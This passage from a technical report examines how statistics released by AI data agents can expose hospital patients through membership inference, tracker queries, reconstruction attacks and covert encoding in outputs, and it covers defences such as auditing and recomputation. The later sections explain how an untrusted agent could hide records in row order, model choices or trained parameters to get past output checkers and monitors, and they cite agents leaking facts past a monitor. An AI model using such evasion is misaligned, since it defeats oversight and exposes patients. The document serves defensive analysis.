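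DeSIA first searches for datasets that would produce exactly the published counts. If the target is in all of them or in none, that shows whether the target is in the real data. Otherwise, it builds 20,000 imitation datasets from the reference data, with the target in about half of them, and calculates the same statistics for each. A simple statistical model then learns which patterns of counts indicate that the target is present.

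The attack identified 10% of the members at a false positive rate of one in 1,000. Given a random member and a random non-member, it would rank the member higher about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Mao and colleagues designed DeSIA mainly for attribute inference. In that version, the attacker knew a person's age, sex, race and area and tried to infer whether the records listed them as Hispanic. The researchers first replaced that entry with a random value for everyone, so the attacker could not guess it from race or other general patterns. DeSIA still got 14% of the targets right at a false positive rate of one in 1,000, while earlier attacks on the same statistics could hardly identify anyone reliably.

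With one statistic for every four people, the formula gives a separation of 0.5, at which the basic test would find about 0.5% of members at the same false positive rate. DeSIA found about twenty times as many, probably because the census tables divide people so finely that a person with an unusual combination of age, sex and race noticeably changes a small count. The formula √(m/n) is therefore a poor guide to the safety of detailed tables.

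The success rates probably overstate the danger for a hospital that enforces a minimum count. In a group of 450 people, many counts by sex, age and race would be below 10, and an output checker would block them. Mao and colleagues also tested the attacks on coarser statistics from another census survey. All of them did worse, though DeSIA still did best.

### What the attacker has to know already

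The main objection to all this is that the attacker needs detailed information about the target as well as data on a comparable population. NIH made the first point in 2008, saying that an attacker would need at least 10,000 of a person's genetic variants and that few people outside research had the technology to obtain them. NIH also knew of no case in which anyone had used the method against its data. It added that the attacker would learn only that the profile was in a dataset, and so whether it belonged to the disease group or the comparison group. But learning that a patient was in the disease group would expose a diagnosis the patient was hiding.

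The objection holds for most strangers. It is weaker for an insurer, an employer's health service or another hospital, which may hold much of the patient's record without knowing about this disease. The agent has seen only mock data, but it doesn't need to know anything about her. It only has to get the averages released, and someone else can compare them with her record.

The reference population is often easier to obtain. Genetic studies publish frequencies for both the patients and the comparison group. In the hospital example, the agent could request the same averages for patients outside the registry, which would look like a sensible comparison in any medical study.

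However, the comparison group has to be a good match. Homer and colleagues warn that its ancestry must resemble that of the mixture and the target, because otherwise the test may detect a difference between populations rather than membership. In the registry, a non-member who also has the disease may score highly simply because she resembles the patients in it. Correlations between attributes can also make the test harder. Gaucher and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Haghifam, Smith and Ullman that an attacker who does not know how the attributes are related may need reference data on more people than the dataset contains.

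These difficulties make a reliable attack on ordinary hospital tables harder than the formula suggests. But a data holder can't rely on them for protection, because it doesn't know what other records an attacker has.

### Why no single cell looks wrong

An output checker would see nothing unusual in the table of 25,000 averages. If half the population has each attribute, each row shows that roughly 500 of the 1,000 patients have it. Every count is far above 10. No patient dominates a figure, because each contributes either 0 or 1, and there are no masked cells to recover by subtraction. So ACRO, the automated checking tool, would pass every row.

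The evidence about any one patient is spread over the whole table. In a single row, her record moves the average by about 0.03 standard deviations (1/√1,000), too little to distinguish from chance. Homer and colleagues make the same point about DNA. A single measurement that leans slightly towards a person's profile is weak evidence, but the sum of hundreds of thousands can be decisive.

A program that averages 25,000 columns is a short loop, so looking for malicious code would not help, and neither would reading the table more carefully. An honest agent might submit the program to describe the patients thoroughly, and an agent that wanted to expose them could submit the same one. The malicious agent might favour common, unrelated attributes, because they keep every count high and give an attacker the most information.

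A checker can at least compare the number of statistics with the number of patients, which takes seconds and does not require access to the records. A release of 25,000 averages for 1,000 people should prompt questions. But DeSIA showed that a release with few statistics per patient can still be unsafe.

### Running the attack before release

The data holder can find this leak by attacking the proposed release, and can do so better than any outsider because it has every member's record. Mao and colleagues recommend this kind of testing before anyone publishes aggregate statistics. At OpenSAFELY, the output checkers cannot see the raw data, so software inside the protected environment would have to run the test and give them the result.

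For the registry, the hospital could set aside 100 patients at random, calculate the averages from the other 900, and score all 1,000 against those averages. The 100 have the same disease but did not contribute to the averages. If both groups score about equally, the scores from this attack reflect only what patients with the disease have in common. If the 900 score clearly higher, someone could use the averages to tell who is in the registry. Repeating this with different groups of 100 would provide enough non-members to estimate a false positive rate as low as one in 1,000.

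The hospital should look at the most exposed patients as well as the average. In 2020, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea used membership inference to test the privacy of machine-learning methods. Gaucher and colleagues report that some people in these tests were far easier to detect than others. A release could protect 990 patients well and still expose ten with unusual combinations of attributes.

If the attack succeeds, the hospital can publish fewer attributes or combine the registry with others to make the group larger. In 2008, NIH considered a version of the first option, publishing detailed results for far fewer variants. Cutting the table from 25,000 averages to 100 would reduce the separation from 5 to 0.3, but the table would lose most of its usefulness to a researcher looking for genes linked to the disease.

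If the attack fails, the hospital learns only that this particular attack does not work. Before DeSIA, a data holder that tested the same census counts with the older methods might well have concluded that the counts were safe. The hospital also has to test each new table together with everything it has already released about the same patients, because an attacker can combine the evidence from all of it.

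## Combining permitted answers to recover a record

Query composition means combining permitted answers to learn something that none of them reveals alone. An attacker can sometimes use it to get an exact value from as few as two figures, whereas membership inference combines weak evidence from many figures to produce a probability.

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a tax database. A user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North, which has only one taxpayer. If the totals were €9,310,000 and €9,268,000 (invented figures), the difference of €42,000 would be what that taxpayer paid. Each total covers many people, so both would pass a check that requires a minimum number of people per answer.

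Averages work the same way, because multiplying an average by the number of patients gives a total. Rounding the averages protects individual patients much less in small groups. If the hospital rounds average stays to one decimal place, the total for its 10,000 patients is uncertain by up to 500 days either way, so subtraction reveals nothing about one person. But for a group of 12 patients, the total is uncertain by only 0.6 days. An attacker who has the averages for those 12 patients and for the same group without one of them can work out that patient's stay to within little more than a day.

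Output checkers look for this kind of subtraction within a table, but it is easier to miss across tables, which ACRO does not compare.

### Why a minimum group size does not stop it

The hospital could refuse any question that covers or leaves out fewer than 10 patients. That would block the second total in the tax example, because it leaves out one person.

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that an attacker can get around limits on how few or how many people a question may cover in almost any database. Its example is an invented college with 12 employees, whose system refuses questions about fewer than 2 people or more than 10. The attacker wants Dodd's salary and knows that she is a woman and a computer science professor. Only Dodd fits that description, so the system refuses a direct question. But it will give the total salary of the five women on the staff, $90,000,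 and of the four who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

This method needs a new pair of groups for each target. Denning and colleagues also describe a "general tracker", a single group that works for every target. In the college, the men can serve as one:

| Group | People | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
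| Men, plus any female computer science professor | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, plus any female computer science professor | 5 | $90,000 |

The first two rows cover each employee once and add up to $194,000. The last two cover everyone once and Dodd a second time, and add up to $209,000. The difference is her salary, and no question covered fewer than five people. If C is the target's description and T is the tracker, the calculation is

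total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(T) − total(not T)

If each query must cover at least k of the n people in a database, any group of between 2k and n − 2k people can be a general tracker. For a hospital with 10,000 patients and a minimum of 10, any group of 20 to 9,980 patients would work, such as all the women. An attacker can usually find a tracker by guessing. Denning and colleagues cite a calculation by Jan Schlörer that often more than 99% of possible groups qualify, if every value of a characteristic is equally common. Describing the target precisely enough to single them out is not hard either. In a medical database that Schlörer studied, ten or fewer characteristics were enough to identify 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients.

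Raising the minimum group size gives little protection unless the minimum is so high that the data become useless. To rule out general trackers, the hospital would have to refuse questions about fewer than 2,500 of its 10,000 patients. A related method that uses two groups still works with a minimum of about 3,300, and trackers for particular individuals usually exist even at higher minimums.

Denning and colleagues mention a more promising restriction. The hospital could divide its patients into fixed blocks of at least 10 and allow only tables made up of whole blocks. Subtracting one table from another could then isolate a block but never one patient. However, researchers couldn't choose their own age bands or combinations of conditions, and if everyone in a block had the same diagnosis, isolating the block would still reveal that diagnosis.

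### How much error defeats a reconstruction

Another option is to add a small error to every answer. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied how large the errors have to be.

Suppose each of n patients either has a diagnosis (1) or does not (0). The attacker can pick any group and ask how many of its members have the diagnosis. The hospital's answer may be wrong by up to E in either direction.

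An attacker with unlimited time could ask about every possible group, then search for any list of ones and zeros that fits every answer to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true one fits. Every list that fits is wrong about at most 4E patients, for the following reason:

- Let w be the number of patients the list wrongly marks as having the diagnosis. One of the attacker's questions was about exactly this group.
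- The true count for the group is 0, so the hospital's answer was at most E.
- The list gives a count of w, which has to be within E of the answer, so w is at most 2E.
- By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most 2E patients as not having the diagnosis.

If the errors never exceed 50, the attacker is wrong about at most 200 of the 10,000 patients. That would be a serious privacy breach for a condition that half of them have. But for the rare diagnosis, this limit doesn't show that the attacker learned anything, because guessing that no patient has it would be wrong about only a handful.

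Asking about every group takes 2ⁿ questions, which is impossible for 10,000 patients. Dinur and Nissim's main result is that if E is much smaller than √n (E = o(√n)), an attacker can recover nearly all the values by asking roughly n(log n)² questions about randomly chosen groups. A computer can do the calculation in a reasonable time, and the share of wrong values shrinks towards zero as n grows.

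The square root comes from how counts vary between random groups. If two lists disagree about 1,000 of the 10,000 patients, their counts for a randomly chosen group typically differ by about 16 or more, half the square root of 1,000. Errors much smaller than that can't hide the disagreement, so random questions soon eliminate every list that is wrong about many patients. The attacker finds a remaining list with linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

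For 10,000 patients, √n is 100 and n(log n)² is around a million. These numbers are only a guide, because the theorem describes what happens as n grows. It does not matter how the hospital produces the errors. Choromanski and Malkin point out in *The Power of the Dinur-Nissim Algorithm* that the attack assumes nothing about the errors except their size.

An output checker would be unlikely to miss a million counts about 10,000 patients. Ordinary tables also group patients by age or district, not at random. An agent's program could group them by an arbitrary rule applied to the patient number, but a code reviewer would have good reason to ask why. The theorem rules out a system that answers unlimited questions with small errors, but it does not show that a few dozen tables are dangerous. A data holder therefore has to limit the number of answers or increase the errors as the answers accumulate.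 This is the idea behind a privacy budget, which is a running total of the privacy lost across all analyses.

### The dispute over the 2010 US census

The best-known test of reconstruction on real publications is the US Census Bureau's test of its own 2010 census tables. The tables covered sex, age, race and ethnicity for areas as small as a city block. To protect confidentiality, the bureau had swapped some households between areas before publication. Its researchers later treated the tables as a set of equations and solved them for individual records, one for each of the 308.7 million people counted.

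John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, reported the results in a 2021 court declaration. About 46% of the reconstructed records matched a confidential record exactly on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, and 71% matched if the age could be off by a year. The researchers then linked the reconstructed records to commercial data with names and addresses, and confirmed that they had attached the right name to about 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

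In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Bureau had not compared its success rate with that of guessing. They generated ages and sexes at random and found that 52.6% matched somebody on the same block. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block was right 77.8% of the time. Together, these two guesses would match on every characteristic in about 41% of cases, not far below the Bureau's 46%. They concluded that the experiment had not demonstrated a credible threat.

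Abowd and colleagues replied in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023) with a more selective test. Using only published data, an attacker could verify that every reconstructed record was correct in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, once ages were grouped into the 38 bands used in the block tables. The test covered 3.4 million people in those blocks who were unique in sex and age and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, so guessing the most common answer would be wrong for all of them. From the reconstruction, the Bureau could infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

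Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the overall match rate proved little without a baseline, but the later result resolves that objection for the people most at risk. Hospital data need the same care, because someone who guesses that no patient has the rare diagnosis will be right more than 99.9% of the time and learn nothing. A test of reconstruction therefore has to measure how often the reconstruction correctly identifies the few patients who have it.

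### Checking each answer against the history

A monitor that keeps every earlier question and answer could in principle catch these combinations. Computer scientists call this query auditing. In the lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov distinguishes offline auditing, which looks for breaches among answers already given, from online auditing, which checks each question before answering it. An offline audit is too late to protect results that have already left the protected environment.

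A simple online monitor could record which patients each figure covers and refuse any figure whose group differs from an earlier one by fewer than 10 patients. This would stop both kinds of tracker, since each uses two groups that differ only by the target. But an agent could evade it by requesting three figures. Suppose 6,000 of the hospital's patients are under 65 and 4,000 are older. The agent obtains the total stay for all 10,000, for the 6,000 younger patients, and for 3,999 of the older ones. Any two of these groups differ by thousands of patients, but subtracting the last two totals from the first leaves one patient's stay.

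To catch this, the monitor has to consider all the figures together. It can write each total as an equation with one unknown per patient, then check whether some combination of the equations leaves a single unknown. If the values can be any number, this is routine linear algebra that a computer can do for thousands of patients.

It gets harder when the values are limited, because the limits give the attacker extra information. Shmatikov illustrates this with three counts that cover four people. In hospital terms:

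- one of patients W, X and Y has the diagnosis
- one of patients Y and Z has it
- one of patients X and Z has it

These equations have many solutions if the variables can take any value, but each patient either has the diagnosis or doesn't. The last two counts mean that either X and Y both have it or neither does. They can't both have it, because the first count would then be at least 2. So neither has it, and W and Z both do.

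Checking for this kind of leak can be computationally intractable. *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) sorts types of statistical question by how hard they are to audit. For some types, a computer can always decide quickly whether the answers determine somebody's value, while for all others the problem is coNP-complete, given a conjecture that was unproved at the time. No known method solves every coNP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan had shown in 2003 that the hard cases include counts of yes/no values, which make up much of any hospital table.

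A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in other cases. The Census Bureau solved its equations for millions of blocks, and a data holder could use similar software to check small tables. But an attacker chooses the questions and may choose ones that are hard to check. If the monitor runs out of time, it has to either refuse to answer or risk revealing a record.

Kleinberg and colleagues also found a quicker test, though it refuses some questions that would have been safe. An attacker can't deduce anyone's diagnosis from the answers if each patient has a counterpart with the opposite diagnosis who appears in exactly the same groups. Swapping their diagnoses would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't show which of them is ill. The test only prevents an attacker from being certain. If ten patients always appear together and nine of them have the diagnosis, all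 ten have a counterpart, so the answers pass the test, but an attacker can be 90% sure that any one of them is ill.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Refusing to answer a dangerous question can itself reveal data. In an example that Shmatikov takes from Kobbi Nissim, an attacker asks for the sum of three people's values and gets 15. Suppose the values are lengths of stay in days, and the attacker then asks for the longest of the three. The monitor refuses. The longest stay must be at least 5 days, and the answer would reveal all three stays only if it were exactly 5. The attacker can therefore infer from the refusal that all three patients stayed 5 days.

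Something similar can happen in ordinary output checking. A checker who withholds a table because a count is below 10 confirms that the count is low. An agent that submitted the same table for one district after another could learn from the rejections which districts have few cases. UK LLC treats zero as a low count, which makes a rejection less informative because it doesn't show whether the district has any cases.

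In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing. The monitor decides whether to refuse a new question without consulting its true answer. It uses only the question itself and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the attacker also has. The attacker could therefore have predicted the decision, so a refusal reveals nothing new.

The drawback is that the monitor has to refuse a question whenever any answer that is still possible would expose someone. In the example, it would always refuse to give the longest stay, even if the stays were 2, 4 and 9 days and the answer "9" would not have shown which patient stayed how long. After a long history of answers, the monitor will refuse many useful questions because at least one possible answer would expose someone.

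*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an alternative in which the auditor works out everything each refusal revealed and adds it to the history before judging the next question. The method covers sums, maxima, minima and mixtures of them, but each audit requires solving a series of optimisation problems. Refusals caused by an exhausted privacy budget need similar care.

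### Accounts and releases outside the history

Even a perfect audit covers only the answers in its records. Two users can each get a total that is harmless on its own, then subtract one from the other to recover an individual record. Instances of one model working for different projects could easily do the same. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, use the term "compositional leakage" for disclosure that occurs only when responses are combined. They consider it the risk most specific to agents and the one least addressed by controls on individual steps. They also cite experiments in which groups of agents disclosed private information even though each agent's contribution was harmless.

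The monitor may also be unable to tell users apart. Wang and colleagues note that many data agents connect to the database through one shared account, so the database cannot identify which user sent a query. The safest response is to treat everyone who studies the same patients as a single analyst and audit all their queries together. Users then gain nothing by colluding through the system, but it may refuse an honest researcher's query because of tables that a stranger requested years earlier.

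Lahjouji and Colaco favour information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and follows them through each step of an agent's work. In their survey, it is the only kind of safeguard that covers both compositional leakage and inference across sessions. Inside a protected environment, labels could show a monitor that two projects' tables draw on the same patients. The monitor would still have to determine whether the tables together expose anyone. The labels also provide no control once the results have left the environment.

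Some of the relevant answers may never have passed through the monitor. The hospital may have published tables in annual reports before it installed the monitor. A patient treated at two hospitals appears in the statistics of both, and neither hospital sees the other's full history. An attacker may also know some of the records already, and each known value removes an unknown from the equations.

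Changes in the data can also expose a record. Denning and colleagues assumed that nobody adds or deletes records during an attack, but a hospital admits patients every day. If the agent runs the same approved program on Monday and again on Tuesday, and one patient with asthma arrives in between, the difference between the two asthma totals is that patient's contribution. A monitor that compares only the text of the questions would treat the second run as a repeat, so it also has to record which patients were in the data each time.

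### Searching for attacks automatically

Since a monitor may not catch every combination, data holders can also attack their own systems to find weak points. Researchers used to devise such attacks largely by hand. *QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) describes software that searches for them automatically.

The attack was tested on Diffix, a commercial system that answers questions about a protected database. Diffix withholds counts below a threshold that varies randomly around 4. For each condition in a question, it adds two random errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, and it rounds the result. The errors depend on the question's wording and the people it covers, so an attacker who repeats a question gets the same answer and can't average the errors away.

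For a count with three conditions, the errors come to about 2.4 in total, far below √n, which is 100 for a database of 10,000 people. Dinur and Nissim's theorem applies to errors this small, and two of the attacks researchers found on Diffix were reconstructions based on their work. Diffix's developers had offered prizes for such attacks, and they added new defences after each successful one.

An earlier program, QuerySnout, was the first to automate the whole attack. It looks for a set of questions, and a rule for combining the answers, that together reveal one unknown fact about a target. It uses an evolutionary search, which keeps many sets of questions at once and gradually improves them. QuerySnout found attacks at least as good as the best ones already known, but it was slow. Even in a restricted query language, there are about 10¹³¹ possible sets of 100 questions.

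QueryCheetah improves a single set of questions through small changes. It needs 25 times as many steps as QuerySnout, but each step is 450 times faster, so the whole search is 18 times faster. Stevanoski and colleagues report that it also found stronger attacks. It found attacks that use parts of the query language nobody had exploited before, and ways around defences the developers had added to stop earlier attacks.

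The extra speed lets a data holder test attacks on many patients' records instead of a few, which matters because some attacks work only on people with unusual records. A hospital could run the search before opening a system to agents and again after each repair. If the search finds no attack, that result applies only to the kinds of question it included, and an agent that submits whole programs has far more options than someone limited to counting questions.

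The latest version of Diffix forbids all questions with conditions, and every known attack of this type on Diffix depends on them. Stevanoski and colleagues say the ban drastically reduces the system's usefulness.

### Tests on six data agents

Wang and colleagues tested whether agents that answer questions about a database would let an adversarial user rebuild protected data from permitted queries. They tested four open-source agents and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent. The agents had access to the data and were supposed to follow the data holder's policy.

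In one version of the attack, the user spread the queries over several turns and combined the answers. In the other, the user gave the agent one broad goal, and the agent planned the queries and combined the answers itself. The table gives the share of tests in which the attack succeeded.

| Who planned the queries | Open-source agents | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 8% to 44% | 0% | 12% |
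| The agent | 20% to 40% | 4% | 12% |

Each system was tested 25 times per technique, using five attack templates on each of five databases, so 4% is one successful attack and 12% is three. The zero for Databricks is weak evidence of safety, because a system that failed one time in ten would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 25 tests. Wang and colleagues also counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single response, so the rates do not measure how often the attacker recovered a complete record.

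A low rate of successful attacks does not always mean a good defence. DataInterpreter, one of the open-source agents, often failed to connect its task to the database at all, which protected the data by accident. Databricks blocked most attempts of every kind to make it break its rules, and often cited the policy it had to follow. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to keep such instructions in the model's context throughout a session. But they note that reconstruction can still succeed, because each query looks harmless when the agent judges it separately.

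The attack's success also depended on the model. The team ran one of the open-source agents, DB-GPT, with four different models. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the attack succeeded in 44% of tests when the user planned the queries and 40% when the agent did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, it succeeded in 16% to 32% of tests when the user planned the queries and 4% to 8% when the agent did. A better model helped most when it had to plan the whole reconstruction, perhaps because the purpose was then easier to recognise. When the user supplied one innocent-looking question at a time, the attack succeeded in 4 of 25 tests even with the best of the four models.

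These agents worked directly on the data, while an agent that writes code on mock data has to get each result past a checker. That should make long sequences of queries slower and easier to notice. But the tests in which the agent did the planning show that some agents can already turn a broad goal into a series of permitted queries that together expose protected data. An untrusted agent could do the same without a malicious user directing it, and could divide the queries among several submissions.

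## Hiding data inside results that look correct

An agent's program that runs on the real records can hide a patient's record in a single table, so the agent may not need a long series of queries to extract it. In covert encoding, also called steganography, a program reads a fact from the records and sets some detail of the result according to that fact. A receiver who knows what the detail means can then recover the fact.

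Membership inference and query composition work on figures that nobody has manipulated, and anyone with the right background information can do the arithmetic. Covert encoding requires a program written to hide data in its output and a receiver who knows the encoding rule. Anyone else sees an ordinary table. Reporting only on large groups does not prevent this, because the hidden fact need not be about anyone in the table. For example, the order of the rows in a table of asthma patients could depend on whether one woman without asthma has a rare diagnosis.

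The receiver of the hidden data can be the agent itself, not only an outside accomplice. An agent that works on mock data writes the program and later receives the results, so it can choose the rule for hiding data in them without coordinating with anyone.

### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the general problem in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter between them and will stop the exchange if anything looks suspicious. Their letters have to look innocent and still convey the plan. In remote analysis, the program running on the records is one prisoner, the agent outside is the other, and the output checker is the warden.

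In 1998, Christian Cachin defined mathematically how hard hidden data is to detect. Applied to programs, his definition compares how likely each possible result is from an honest program and from one that hides data. If the probabilities are identical, nobody can tell the programs apart by examining their results. If they are nearly identical, a checker can do only slightly better than chance.

Cachin measured the difference with relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A simpler measure, d, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of results. A checker who stops some results and releases the rest is picking out one such group, so

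share of data-carrying results stopped ≤ share of honest results stopped + d

If d is 0.02 and the checker wrongly stops 1% of honest results, it can stop at most 3% of the results that carry data. More time, better training or a more capable AI monitor cannot raise that limit if the monitor sees only the results.

The size of d depends on how much honest results vary. If honest agents list diagnoses in many different orders, a program can hide data in the order without looking odd, but if they all list them alphabetically, any other order stands out. Ritchie and Smith point out that researchers make many subjective choices in selecting and preparing data, while statistical offices produce their own tables by tightly defined rules. They see this variety as an obstacle to an outside attacker, who cannot predict what the researcher did. The same variety makes it easier for an agent that writes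 the program to hide data in the results.

Nobody has measured how tables from honest agents vary in a working research environment, so a checker cannot calculate d there. Experiments do show, however, that screening messages can fail. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some recent AI agents got a fact past a monitor after being told to keep it confidential.

### Counting the room in a result

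A data holder can limit the danger, even without knowing any of these probabilities, by counting how many versions of a result a checker would accept. If there are k acceptable versions, the choice among them can carry at most log₂(k) bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question. One acceptable version leaves no choice and so carries nothing, two can carry up to one bit, and each further doubling allows one more.

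Suppose the hospital's table has 20 rows, one for each diagnosis, and the rules do not fix their order. There are 20 × 19 × … × 1 possible orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and each gives a correct table. The order can therefore carry about 61 bits of hidden data.

The choice of a statistical model leaves less room for hidden data. An analyst studying length of stay might reasonably adjust for home district or not, use days or their logarithm, and include or exclude patients who died in hospital. These three choices give eight possible specifications, so picking one can encode 3 bits per run.

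| What the rules leave open | Versions a checker would accept | Most that one release can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: 20 rows in a fixed order | 1 | 0 bits |
| One of 8 model specifications | 8 | 3 bits |
| The order of 20 rows | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 61 bits |

A single bit can reveal whether a particular patient has the rare diagnosis. Picking out one patient among 10,000 takes about 13 bits. Seven patients in the hospital's table have the diagnosis, and there are about 2 × 10²⁴ ways to choose seven people from 10,000, so identifying all seven takes about 81 bits. Two tables whose rows can be in any order could hold that much information, and so could 27 runs of the model. An agent that submits dozens of variants a day could reach 27 runs quickly.

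These figures are upper limits because the receiver must be able to tell which version the program chose, and a checker who would accept each version on its own may still notice something strange across 27 of them. But k can be larger than it looks, because it counts every version a checker would accept, including false ones. A checker who cannot see the records would accept a count of 213 as readily as the true 214, so every figure in the table adds some room for hidden data.

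### Fixed formats and rounding

The simplest defence is to allow only one valid output for each query on a given dataset. FL-Net, a system for studying medical records held at several sites, comes close to this for simple counts. Its users send predefined queries, and each site rounds patient counts before releasing them and withholds the count for any group below a set threshold. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) reports that three repeated runs of each query gave identical counts at all four test sites. The published example counts, such as 410 women and 580 patients on diabetes medication, are all multiples of ten.

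Repeatability is useful here because unexplained differences between two runs could be used to hide data. The test shows that the system behaves consistently with its own queries, but it did not involve a hostile program. A user limited to predefined queries has little opportunity to submit one.

Even a fixed format can leave room to hide data when counts are low. If the rare diagnosis has too few patients to release, an agent may merge that diagnosis with another to follow the disclosure rules. In a table of 20 diagnoses, it has 19 others to choose from, so its choice can carry about 4 bits. The hospital can remove this choice by having its own software merge the rows according to a list drawn up in advance.

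Rounding a result limits how much data a program can hide in it, but less than one might expect. Suppose a checker would believe any count between 150 and 249. A program could hide about 6.6 bits by choosing among those 100 values. Rounding to the nearest ten leaves about ten values, or 3.3 bits, so making the count ten times less precise only halves the amount of data it can hide. The data holder also has to do the rounding itself, after the program has finished.

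Rounding makes some legitimate results useless. If patients on one treatment stay 5.2 days on average and patients on another stay 5.4, both averages round to five days, which hides a difference that may matter across thousands of admissions. The hospital would have to release the decimals and use another defence for those figures.

### Specifications settled before the data are seen

A data holder can require the agent to commit to the specification before its program reads the records. An agent that has seen only mock data cannot base its choice among the eight models on any patient's record, so the choice carries no information about the patients. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) argues that it should be possible to support any statistical analysis specified in advance if it covers a large enough population.

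Legitimate analyses often require decisions that nobody can make before seeing the data. The agent may plan to model average stay in days, but if the real records include a few patients who stayed most of a year, it makes sense to model the logarithm of the stay instead. If the program makes that decision itself, it is choosing after reading the records, and a program written to leak data could base the choice on a single patient's diagnosis. Measuring the privacy lost when someone explores raw data and then decides what to do is known as the Fienberg problem. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* describes it as an open research question.

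An agent outside the protected environment can avoid much of this by choosing each model between programs. The first program stops after reporting a standard measure of how uneven the stays are. Once the checker releases that figure, the agent picks the next model and submits a new program. Everything the agent knows about the patients then comes from earlier releases, so its choice cannot reveal anything those releases did not already contain. This adds a round of checking at each step, and the extra figures may help someone learn about patients by combining results. The measure of unevenness also needs its own protection, because the program could falsify it.

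The agent can also write the decision into its plan as a rule, such as "use the logarithm if the longest 1% of stays make up more than a fifth of all days". A reviewer can judge beforehand whether the rule makes statistical sense, and the data holder can confirm afterwards that the program followed it. But a long analysis may involve dozens of these decisions, and the agent will not foresee all of them.

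A model installed inside the environment is harder to control because it reads the records while it works. Each small choice it makes about cleaning or grouping them can depend on what it has read.

### Recomputation by the data holder

Neither a fixed format nor a fixed specification prevents a program from printing false figures. The hospital can rule that out by recalculating the table from the records with its own code and releasing that version. Rerunning the agent's program would not be enough, because it could hide data the same way both times.

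For counts, averages and common regressions, the agent might not need to submit a program. It could describe the table it wants, and the hospital's code could produce it. The agent would then control only what it requests, not the digits or layout of the result. As long as the agent is outside the hospital's system and knows only what the hospital has already released, its choice of request can't reveal anything new.

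Recomputation is much less practical for an unusual analysis. Writing an independent version may take as much work as the original, which defeats the purpose of using an agent. Two versions written in good faith may also produce different results. Ritchie and Smith note that it is extremely difficult to determine exactly which data and manipulations produced a published result, and cite the many failed attempts at replication. If the hospital releases the agent's figures despite small differences from its own, the agent's program can hide data in those differences. The safe course is to release the hospital's figures whenever the two disagree.

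Methods that rely on random numbers raise a similar problem, because two runs can give different results without any error. To deal with this, the hospital can itself choose the starting number for the random sequence, so that anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same answer.

### How likely this is with ordinary statistics

Specialists in output checking have mostly dismissed the risk of data being hidden in results. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, describe hiding records in traditional results as high-effort, high-risk and low-reward. They report no evidence that anyone has misused a protected environment in this way.

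They make an exception for people who submit code and never see the records, who have a "theoretical incentive" to hide individual values in a regression. But they consider the practical risk small, because the transformations this requires have no genuine statistical use and any check of the code would expose them.

That reassurance depends on somebody checking the code, which OpenSAFELY does not require before a program runs. It also applies to some kinds of hiding more than others. A transformation with no statistical purpose should look strange to a reviewer, but a choice between two reasonable specifications has an obvious innocent explanation. How well reviewers can find such code by reading it is a separate question. The absence of known cases is weak evidence here, as it was for the LISSY job server.

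### Trained models have the most room

Ritchie and colleagues are more worried about machine-learning models. A very large statistical model might have a hundred or so coefficients, while a machine-learning model may have millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers often store these in a file that people can't read. Two training runs with no hidden data can also produce different parameters and predict equally well, so a reviewer has no single correct value to compare a parameter with, and k in the counting rule is enormous.

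*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) measured how much hidden data a model can carry. In its scenario, a malicious supplier provides training code to a data holder, who runs it in a secure environment with no outside connection, tests the finished model and releases it if it is accurate. The supplier sees only the model, not the data or the training. An agent that submits training code written on mock data is in the same position.

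The researchers used public collections of images and text in place of sensitive records. One model, which sorted small pictures into ten categories, had 460,000 parameters. With 8.3 million bits of training data hidden in it, its accuracy fell from 92.89% to 92.75%, or 14 more mistakes on the 10,000 test pictures. A data holder could easily attribute that difference to chance.

The hospital's entire patient file would fit in that model. If age, sex, district, length of stay and diagnosis take about 40 bits per patient, the records of all 10,000 patients come to 400,000 bits, about a twentieth of what the model carried.

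A text classifier carried 57 million bits of hidden data, enough for about 70% of the documents used to train it. Accuracy rose by 0.02 percentage points in one version and fell by 0.11 in another. Accuracy is the usual test of whether a model is good enough to release, but it is almost no help in detecting whether the model contains records. Song and colleagues explain that a model may need only a fraction of its capacity for its official task, leaving the rest available for other uses.

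Keeping the model on the data holder's computers and releasing only its answers reduces the leak but does not stop it. In another experiment, the receiver could only send the model artificial images, which did not have to show faces, and see whether it answered "male" or "female". Song and colleagues used those answers to reconstruct 17 faces from the training data. The model's accuracy was half a percentage point lower than normal.

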